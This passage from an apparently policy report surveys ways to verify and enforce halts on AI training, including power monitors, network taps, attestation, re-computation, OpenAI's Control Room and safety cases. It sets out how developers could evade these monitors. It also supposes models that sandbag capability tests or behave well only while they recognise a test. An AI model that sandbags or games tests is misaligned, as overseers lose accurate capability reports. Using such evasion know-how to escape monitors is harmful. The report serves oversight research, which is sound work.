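Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they might miss training disguised in a new way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead built a monitor using recordings of only the declared work, inference and idling. It raised an alarm when the current no longer matched those recordings. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, after a median of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so the verifier would have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

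This method's weak point is the recording of declared work, because the developer could secretly run training during it. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor still raised no alarms on declared work and still recognised openly run training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem.

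A single power meter for a whole site would be easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the roughly once-a-second pulse in power use that appears when thousands of chips pause together to exchange results. In simulations, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid the pulse well, and a day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, this variation also increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267 percent. These results are encouraging, but they don't include measurements from a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar cycle could cause false alarms.

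### Why power is a poor measure of compute

A compute threshold or cap requires the verifier to know how much work the chips did, as well as what kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that power alone gives a weak answer. The energy E that a meter records is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ their average energy per operation, and E₀ the overhead, such as cooling. The verifier sees only E. Energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and even the values the chip multiplies, all of which the developer controls. A developer can therefore run the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on hidden work.

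Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. It is a worst case that may not be achievable, but one schedule that used as much energy as honest work hid at least 41 percent.

If the verifier can also re-run the declared work and restrict how the chips operate, the bound falls to 5.9 percent. If this figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the developer could still hide about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough to cross California's threshold.

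### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Verifiers could also make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry answers to customers, which are short pieces of text, but not the updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors can check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth.

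Al Ramiah and colleagues object that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth once needed. This is a serious problem for loose bandwidth limits but less so for tight ones. A 100-megabit-per-second link can carry about three million tokens of text a second, but the 800-gigabyte update from the example of hidden sites would take almost 18 hours to cross it. Even if the pods, like those sites, combined their results only every 500 steps, training would take about 14 times as long.

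A limit on communication between pods doesn't restrict training within a single pod. A pod of 128 H100s has enough memory to train a 400-billion-parameter model, and at 40 percent utilisation it could perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Many pods could also generate trial answers for reinforcement learning, since that work is inference and outputs text. The limit is therefore better at stopping large pretraining runs than at stopping the later training that now accounts for much of the progress in capabilities.

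### Recording the traffic

Network taps are devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing them on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. Their design works as follows:

1. A device rewrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as arbitrary numbers in its header, and adjusts its timing.
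2. It computes a hash of the content and sends only the hash to the verifier.
3. The developer keeps the full content and uses an optical splitter to check that nothing but hashes reaches the verifier.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching content to a secure facility, which checks that the declared work produced it.

Random sampling works here as it does for serial numbers. However much traffic there is, 3,200 checks give the verifier a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of catching a developer who falsifies one record in a thousand.

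Taps at the edge of a site can't detect work that stays inside it. They are meant to stop the developer from getting the results out, but a developer could hide a newly trained model in ordinary-looking answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that with a sample of the answers re-run as a check, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

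This does not help if the developer uses the hidden model for research inside the same site. Baker and colleagues therefore consider taps between the chips to capture the data they exchange during training. These taps would have to handle far more data, and the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

### Attestation

With attestation, the chip itself produces the evidence by computing a hash of the software it loads and signing the hash with a secret key it holds. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved software's hash. Confidential computing, which creates the protected areas proposed for capability evaluations, also keeps the chip's owner from reading or changing the program and its data. The verifier learns which program a genuine chip ran, but not what data it processed.

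Knowing which program ran doesn't always show whether the chips were training a model, because flexible software can both train a model and run one. The verifier also has to connect a signed record to a particular model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a signed record of training that includes short digests of the weights taken during training. A verifier can compute the digest of the final model and check that it appears in the record.

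The main security problem is that the chip's owner has unlimited time and physical access to it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that attackers can defeat a chip's attestation under these conditions. If they extracted the signing key, they could forge the chip's statements and also defeat a location check. A state might also suspect that a foreign manufacturer had built in a backdoor. For such reasons, *OVIG* (2026) calls attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary". Attestation is more useful against a company that rents chips from a cloud provider, since the company never has physical access to them.

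### Metering, licences and hardware-enabled guarantees

A secure chip could also count the operations it performs. The verifier could then add up the signed counts from every chip in a run to get the run's total compute, without estimating utilisation. The chips would have to identify which run each operation belonged to and avoid counting the same work twice.

Expiring licences would let regulators use such a meter to enforce a halt. The chip would work only while it held a valid licence, for a set time or number of operations, and regulators would stop renewing it once a trigger fired. The length of the licence limits how quickly a halt can take effect. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP before a new 90-day licence expired, but only 2.4 × 10²⁵ before a seven-day licence did. Refusing to renew a general licence would also stop the chips from serving customers.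 A licence only for training would avoid this, but the chip would have to recognise training.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines these functions in one design, called flexHEG. A small programmable "guarantee processor" sits between each AI chip and the rest of the system, so it can inspect everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure protects both and wipes their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The processors on different chips can exchange signed messages and prove statements about a whole run. For example, they can prove that it used less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact total.

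The processor could also enforce rules, such as requiring a capability evaluation at regular intervals during training and stopping training if the score passed a threshold. No one at the company would have to carry out this conditional halt. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might train the model to underperform on the test, and that detecting this without exposing secrets is very difficult. The processor could then apply the rule correctly and still let training continue after the model's true capability had passed the threshold.

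The hardware requirements are also demanding. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor must be fast enough to run its checks, and it needs a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and protection against attacks that get through the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

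### Re-running parts of the work

Re-computation tests whether the developer's account of a training run is true. Shavit rejects re-running everything, because this would cost as much as the original training. The verifier instead checks a random sample:

1. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the code, data, settings and random seeds used in between.
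2. The developer sends the verifier a hash of this record, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
3. Only then does the verifier choose segments of the run at random.
4. The developer loads the starting weights and data for those segments onto a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak them.
5. The cluster repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with the next saved weights in the record.

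A mismatch means the developer's account of that segment is false, unless there is an innocent technical cause. If the accounts of m segments are false and the verifier re-runs a fraction f of all segments, the chance of finding at least one false account is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. The table shows this chance for a run divided into 10,000 segments.

| Fraction re-run | 1 false segment | 10 false | 100 false | 300 false |
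|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | 95 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 40 percent | 99 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 65 percent | Over 99 percent | Over 99 percent |

Sampling is good at catching widespread cheating but is likely to miss a single false segment. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies whether sealed records of the loss and the size of each weight update can help a verifier choose which segments to re-run. Re-running 1 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take a cluster of 1,000 H100s about 29 days at 40 percent utilisation. That is acceptable for an audit after training but too slow for a trigger that has to stop a run within days, so the verifier would have to check segments while training continued.

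A developer could submit a genuine record of a small run to account for chips that spent most of their time on a large one. To catch this, Shavit wants each chip to save a hash of the weights in its memory at random times. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explains every hash they found.

If chips save a hash once every ten days on average, 95 percent of those in use will have saved at least one after a month (1 − e⁻³). Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 chips a year, out of 10 million, for a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need to examine about 77,000. If chips were three times as fast, the smaller run would use fewer of them, so inspectors would need to examine about 232,000. If each inspector examined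 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

As with hidden checkpoints, the verifier must also account for any compute that the declared work did not need. Establishing how long that work should have taken is one of the unsolved research problems Baker and colleagues list.

### When honest runs don't match

Repeating a computation on AI chips often gives a slightly different result. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. The order varies with the chip, software version and workload. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced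 80 different answers.

Researchers have a practical way to check inference. The developer and verifier use the same random seed, and the verifier checks how closely each token matches the one its own copy of the model would have chosen. When the developer is honest, more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a heavily compressed version of itself. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier can process all the tokens in parallel.

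Training is harder to check because each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow. Checking short segments limits this growth but requires storing more saved weights. The verifier can also accept small differences within a boundary, which *OVIG* sets from the variation seen in honest runs. Widening the boundary reduces false accusations but gives a dishonest developer more room to alter the training. If an honest segment has a 0.1 percent chance of failing and the verifier re-runs 100 segments, an honest developer has about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure. The verifier should therefore retest a failed segment on matching hardware before anyone declares a violation.

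Exact reproduction would remove the need for a boundary. Software that forces a fixed order of operations can already achieve it when both sides use the same chips and code. *ReplayAudit* reports that a 2026 system called Hawkeye reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips exactly on an ordinary processor. This could let a verifier check the work on simpler hardware that is easier to trust, though ordinary processors are much slower at matrix multiplication.

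Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. They would avoid both re-running the computation and secrecy problems, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 41 days to produce the proofs for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Six layers of verification

None of these methods alone is reliable enough against a determined state. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

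| Layer | What the verifier learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Unsolved security problems; untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Whether data exchanged between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-computation | Whether declared work is genuine and accounts for all the compute | Needs trusted clusters and better models of expected power use |
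| Whistleblower programmes | What staff have seen | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

Several imperfect layers are valuable when they fail independently. If two layers each miss 20 percent of violations for unrelated reasons, 4 percent will get past both, but if the same flaw defeats both, 20 percent will. A stolen signing key would not affect a power meter, and an engineer could still report what happened despite a forged record or a disguised workload. But network taps and re-computation both rely on trusted clusters to analyse secret data, so a backdoor in those clusters could defeat both layers.

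*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes one scheme for making private computations verifiable that puts less trust in the AI chips. Ordinary data centres would have simple, narrow-purpose verification hardware, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified could analyse sensitive data without revealing it. Rival states would then have to examine a few simple devices and one shared facility instead of millions of complex chips. The scheme is meant to work even if developers can spread training over many small sites and algorithms improve quickly.

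### What exists and how long the rest would take

By late 2026, researchers had tested parts of these systems but no complete one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in mid-2026, describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a re-computation pilot on a rack of H200s, using network taps and the token-matching method from *DiFR*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes its findings, including the failures. Both companies want to build this technology, so the results of the independent attacks will be better evidence than the companies' own optimistic assessments.

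| Method | Status in late 2026 | Estimate of time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classification from power | Tested on real chips; simulated for whole sites | None given |
| Network taps at the edge of a site | Detailed design; taps also part of Amodo's pilot | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration device, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
| Attestation | Available on some chips, but not secure against states | None given |
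| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Designs only | Under two years to design and test one version that fits existing chips, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Re-computation | Pilot under way; methods for training still in research | None given |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Verified rules for all data-centre computing | Not possible yet | Up to five years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |

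The estimates are compatible because they refer to different stages. A few engineers can build a demonstration in months, but installing secure devices in every large data centre and convincing a rival state to rely on them takes years. Baker and colleagues give no date and warn that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. A halt within the next year or two would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, staff and intelligence, with power meters and bandwidth limits as the most readily available technical support.

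### Objections

The strongest objection is that a state has the money and time to attack any device on its own territory. Shavit replies that most physical attacks leave damage that inspectors can find, especially if the chips have tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors then need to detect at least one attack rather than prevent them all, which is easier when a large run needs thousands of chips. Looking for damage doesn't help against a flaw built in during manufacturing. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique can rule out such flaws against a capable adversary, so they designed their network device to work without any processor that both sides must trust.

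Remote shutdown creates a different danger, because whoever controls it could disable another country's AI systems during a conflict. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a description of remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven". Petrie and colleagues would keep the mechanism that responds to tampering separate so that nobody could trigger it remotely, and would let a group of states approve rule changes. But refusing to renew a licence has much the same effect as a kill switch. If every state must approve a renewal, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by withholding approval. Requiring every state to approve a refusal would let a cheating state veto its own halt. Verification doesn't require the power to shut chips down, so states could agree to devices that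 only report.

Monitoring could also leak the secrets it is meant to protect. Hashes and trusted clusters reduce this risk for code and weights, but a cluster that processes several developers' secrets would be a very attractive target for spies. Sensors are also a risk, since researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from a chip's magnetic signals. A slow meter for a whole site should reveal much less than a fast probe on each chip, so there is reason to use the least detailed measurement that can still detect training.

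Millions of chips already in use lack the security features that on-chip methods need. Verifiers could add meters and network taps to these chips, and Scher and Thiergart think one form of hardware-enabled guarantee could be retrofitted too. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, owners would have to switch off any chips whose work verifiers still could not check.

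## Confirming that training has stopped and deciding when it may resume

To confirm a halt, a verifier first has to know which training it covers. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller training continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The second stage would have been much harder for an outsider to check. Large and small runs do the same kind of work on the same kind of chips, so an outsider couldn't tell from a power meter which was on hold.

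### From one run to all research

| What stops | What the verifier must establish | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| One run | That nobody is still training this model or a copy of it | Restart the run under another name |
| All RL on the strongest models | Which models count as the strongest, and that the developer isn't updating any of them | Move the effort to pretraining, or to RL on slightly weaker models |
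| All training above a compute limit | How much compute every large run has used | Split the work into runs below the limit |
| Research experiments too | What small experiments are for, and what the staff are working on | Experiment on a few chips at an undeclared site |

A narrow halt burdens the developer less, but it isn't easier to check. The verifier has to recognise a particular model among many if the halt covers one run, or judge the purpose of an experiment if it covers research. A ban on training of any size would avoid both problems, because the verifier would only have to tell training from other uses of the chips.

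### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

The developer also needs a way to carry out the halt. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any of them. It connects every research job that runs a model, including the generation of trial answers for reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how a stop works:

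1. A monitoring model checks what the model in training is reasoning and doing, and flags a problem.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software rejects the request, and the job can generate nothing more.

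OpenAI says a job stops within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. There is a delay because the software stores permissions for a short time, so a job can continue until its stored permission expires. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until the system is working again. Control Room covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. The company has separate procedures for taking customer-facing models offline.

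The 35-second limit applies to a model's output. An RL run needs a constant supply of new trial answers from the model, so it soon has nothing to learn from once the output stops. Pretraining uses existing text instead of the model's output, so the limit does not cover it.

When a stop is this fast, most of the delay comes from deciding to stop. Under OpenAI's alert procedure, suspicious activity can continue for about an hour. A run that uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day would perform 8.3 × 10²² FLOP in that hour, compared with 8.1 × 10²⁰ in the 35 seconds a stop can take. For some events, OpenAI has removed the human decision. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

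OpenAI could let a verifier test Control Room by ordering stops and timing them. If 5 percent of jobs kept running after a stop order, a test of 59 randomly chosen jobs would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). But if the verifier chose from Control Room's list, the sample could never include a job that wasn't connected to Control Room. The verifier would do better to choose chips at random and make OpenAI show which job each one is running. The verifier could also watch a power meter while OpenAI stopped every research job at a site, since the site's power use should fall within about a minute.

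Passing these tests would be good evidence that OpenAI can stop its jobs quickly, but weak evidence that the jobs stay stopped, because staff could restart a job under a new ID or copy the model to a site without Control Room.

### Sending all compute to customers

The AI Futures Project's simplest halt is easier to check from outside. Companies may use their compute only to serve existing models to external customers, and any chips those customers don't need must stand idle. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until there are rules for resuming training, and thinks the US government could impose it with essentially no preparation.

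In the illustrative example behind Dean and Larsen's compute cap, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute. Sales to customers would have to roughly triple to absorb that much, and many chips would therefore probably stand idle. Idle chips would be expensive, but they would help the verifier because they are easier to recognise than chips running a model.

The main loophole is that much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model. If a developer keeps one in ten of the trial answers it generates, generating all of them takes about 77 percent of the run's compute (2 / 2.6, using the earlier formula). A developer could have an outside firm buy access as a customer, generate and grade answers during the halt, and hand them over when training resumes. These answers would be less useful than those generated during normal training, because they would all come from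 the same frozen model, whereas in normal training the model improves between rounds. A ban on buying AI-generated data would make this illegal, but auditors would still have to detect it.

A strict halt would also stop safety research that needs compute, although one purpose of a halt is to give safety researchers time. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt this research but concedes that auditors would struggle to distinguish it from capabilities research.

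Within the United States, the group thinks that harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the rule, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies with almost the same access as employees. In a halt between countries that have made no preparations, it thinks each might have to shut down the large majority of its chips temporarily. This would be the easiest halt to verify, because a 10-megawatt site that draws almost no power can't be training a large model, but few governments would accept such a shutdown for long.

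### Research continues after training stops

Even if every large training run stops, researchers can keep looking for methods that make the next one cheaper. The effect of this work would appear only after the halt, or in a secret run during it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore examines how countries could verify limits on research itself. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has helped draft an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

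Scher notes that about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s are more than most consumers own, but he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The problem is less severe because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need enough chips to be noticeable. It also helps that few people, probably tens of thousands, have the necessary skills. Scher expects a criminal ban to reduce frontier research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

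His catalogue contains 28 mechanisms, five of which are not verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Number | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, short-notice inspections | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence are straightforward |
| Declared AI organisations | 12 | AI review of all code, resident auditors, statements signed by several employees | Signed statements are straightforward; code review needs proof that it happens every time |
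| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, scanning what models write | Needs substantial research |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting models that can do AI research | Company security probably can't stop a well-resourced state |

The simplest mechanisms have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The US nuclear regulator has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. A less encouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none has ever done so. Signed statements cost little, but Scher thinks they would do little against a highly competent adversary.

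For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated review of code and of what models write, with human inspectors seeing only suspicious cases. Checking the training runs on monitored chips for new methods would be particularly useful, because a secret group could develop a better algorithm on eight chips but would need a large cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors monitor every large cluster, the group can't use one without revealing the algorithm.

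That check doesn't help if the group has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem. The problem will get worse as AI systems take over research, because a secret project will then need chips but few people. In the earlier whistleblower example, cutting the number of people who know about a site from 50 to 10 lowers the chance of a report within a year from 64 to 18 percent.

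### Breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb if it abandoned its commitments. The same idea can set the threshold for a halt. If D is the compute that a dangerous system takes, C the compute already used to train the best permitted model, and R the rate at which a violator could continue training that model, the breakout time is

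B = (D − C) / R

The threshold for C has to be low enough that B is longer than the time other parties need to detect and stop the violation.

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP, that a company could switch 100,000 H100s from serving customers to training, and that verifiers and governments need 90 days to notice and respond. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The threshold can then be no higher than 10²⁷ − 3.1 × 10²⁶ = 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

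This margin shrinks if research continues. The table assumes that training efficiency normally triples in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, and that a violator can apply all the new methods to the existing model.

| Research during a one-year halt | Breakout time at the end, with the threshold at 6.9 × 10²⁶ | Threshold that would keep it at 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 6.9 × 10²⁶ |
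| A tenth of the normal rate | 81 days | 6.6 × 10²⁶ |
| The normal rate | 30 days | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |

With research at its normal rate, the threshold would have to be about nine times lower from the start. Lowering it later would not help, because the company would already have the larger model. With research at a tenth of the normal rate, the top of Scher's range, the threshold would hardly change. Limits on research would therefore make a large difference even if many people broke them.

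More chips would also shorten the breakout time. If the violator's stock grew 2.6-fold during the year and research continued normally, the breakout time would fall from 90 days to about 12. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that unused compute would build up during an international halt and could lead to very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed.

D is the least certain input because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Forecasters can directly estimate how long rivals outside the halt would take to catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States alone halted, because many of China's gains come from American models and algorithms.

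### OpenAI's conditions for continuing a run

OpenAI's September guidelines for frontier RL runs apply to both starting and continuing a run, so they could also serve as a condition for ending a halt. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deploying a system, which by then already exists. One difficulty is that a safety case for a training run also has to cover what the model may become.

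According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the developer should provide evidence about three things:

- Alignment training: AI and human reviewers have checked the training data, the company has repaired tasks that reward cheating, and it tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- Containment: several layers of security protect the test environments and the systems that host them, testers keep attacking them to find weaknesses, and nobody can alter the records of what the models did.
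- Monitoring: the monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time.

Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The final reviewers are senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

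The vetoes make it easier to stop a run than to continue it, which is a sensible default when the evidence is uncertain. But everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI, and the head of research is judging the company's own research programme. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument but have no veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

The AI Futures Project proposes that several independent assessors with employee-level access each estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would set a limit for the weighted average of their estimates. The group's example is a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per company per month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group calls its figure "enormously high" and contrasts it with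 the limit for aircraft, a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It proposes such a high limit because it thinks development at full speed could be far more dangerous. It also warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

### What evidence would be enough

All these procedures depend on a standard of evidence that nobody has yet defined. When OpenAI paused its largest run in August, it said it would "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", without saying what kind of evidence or how much. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's later proposal for rules shared between developers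 also leaves open how a developer would pass the first safety check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Hilton, Buhl and colleagues support safety cases, but their *Safety Cases* lists open questions about how to construct and use them.

The lack of a standard matters more for some claims than for others. The table lists four claims a developer might make before resuming training.

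| Claim | Possible evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment contains the model | Attacks by expert testers with a fixed budget | Yes, by repeating the attacks |
| The monitors catch misbehaviour | Detection rate for planted incidents | Yes, for known kinds of incident |
| Training doesn't reward cheating | Review of a random sample of tasks and graders | Partly |
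| The model will still behave well when it is more capable or no longer thinks it is being tested | No accepted measure | No |

A halt that followed a security failure could therefore end on evidence that outsiders can check. Such evidence could not end a halt caused by doubt about the model's aims, because even if a developer showed that incidents were rare, a model that recognises tests might behave well only until training resumes.

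Collecting the evidence also requires running the model, because showing that incidents are rare can take tens of thousands of clean runs. A ban on all use of the model inside the company would prevent those runs. The commitment should therefore allow a fixed amount of testing and small-scale training under stricter containment, as OpenAI did in August, and the verifier should count the compute this work uses.

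The parties can at least agree in advance who will judge the claims that nobody can yet measure, and what happens if the judges disagree. A halt that continues until the judges approve resumption protects against a premature restart but could last indefinitely, which would discourage developers from signing up. One that expires unless the judges renew it is easier to accept, but it lets a developer resume by waiting for it to expire.

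## What developers did when thresholds came near

Developers reached or approached their own thresholds several times before any of them announced a pause in training. In 2025 they responded with extra safeguards, and in April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from general release. OpenAI went further that summer and stopped parts of its research, mostly because of what its models had done and only once because of a threshold in its safety framework.

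### Safeguards while training continued

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third of its AI Safety Levels (ASL-3). The threshold concerned whether a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people with access to the model scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. It added filters against dangerous requests, tightened security around the model's weights, and continued training.

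Eight days before the release, Anthropic had revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand the most sophisticated insiders. This relaxed the standard just as the company needed to meet it. Government institutes tested the model's capabilities, but Anthropic itself judged whether its security was good enough.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rated the system High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In June, the company had described the safeguards, outside testing and security controls it was preparing as its models approached this threshold. The safeguards were ready on the day of release, so the threshold caused no delay that outsiders could see.

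Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for weapons of mass destruction. It did not find that either had reached a critical level. Google responded with more testing and safeguards and kept both models available. It published the first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available, so outsiders had little chance to question its assessment beforehand.

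None of these thresholds required a halt if the safeguards were adequate, so all three companies could follow their frameworks without stopping any training. When Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, they acted as if it had. Filtering some requests because of that uncertainty is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a computing cluster idle.

### A dispute over what a threshold required

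OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release. It alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

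OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that experts within the company, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

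OpenAI may have intended the narrower reading all along. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model. But a company that clarifies a rule on the day it applies can choose the reading that lets it go ahead. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

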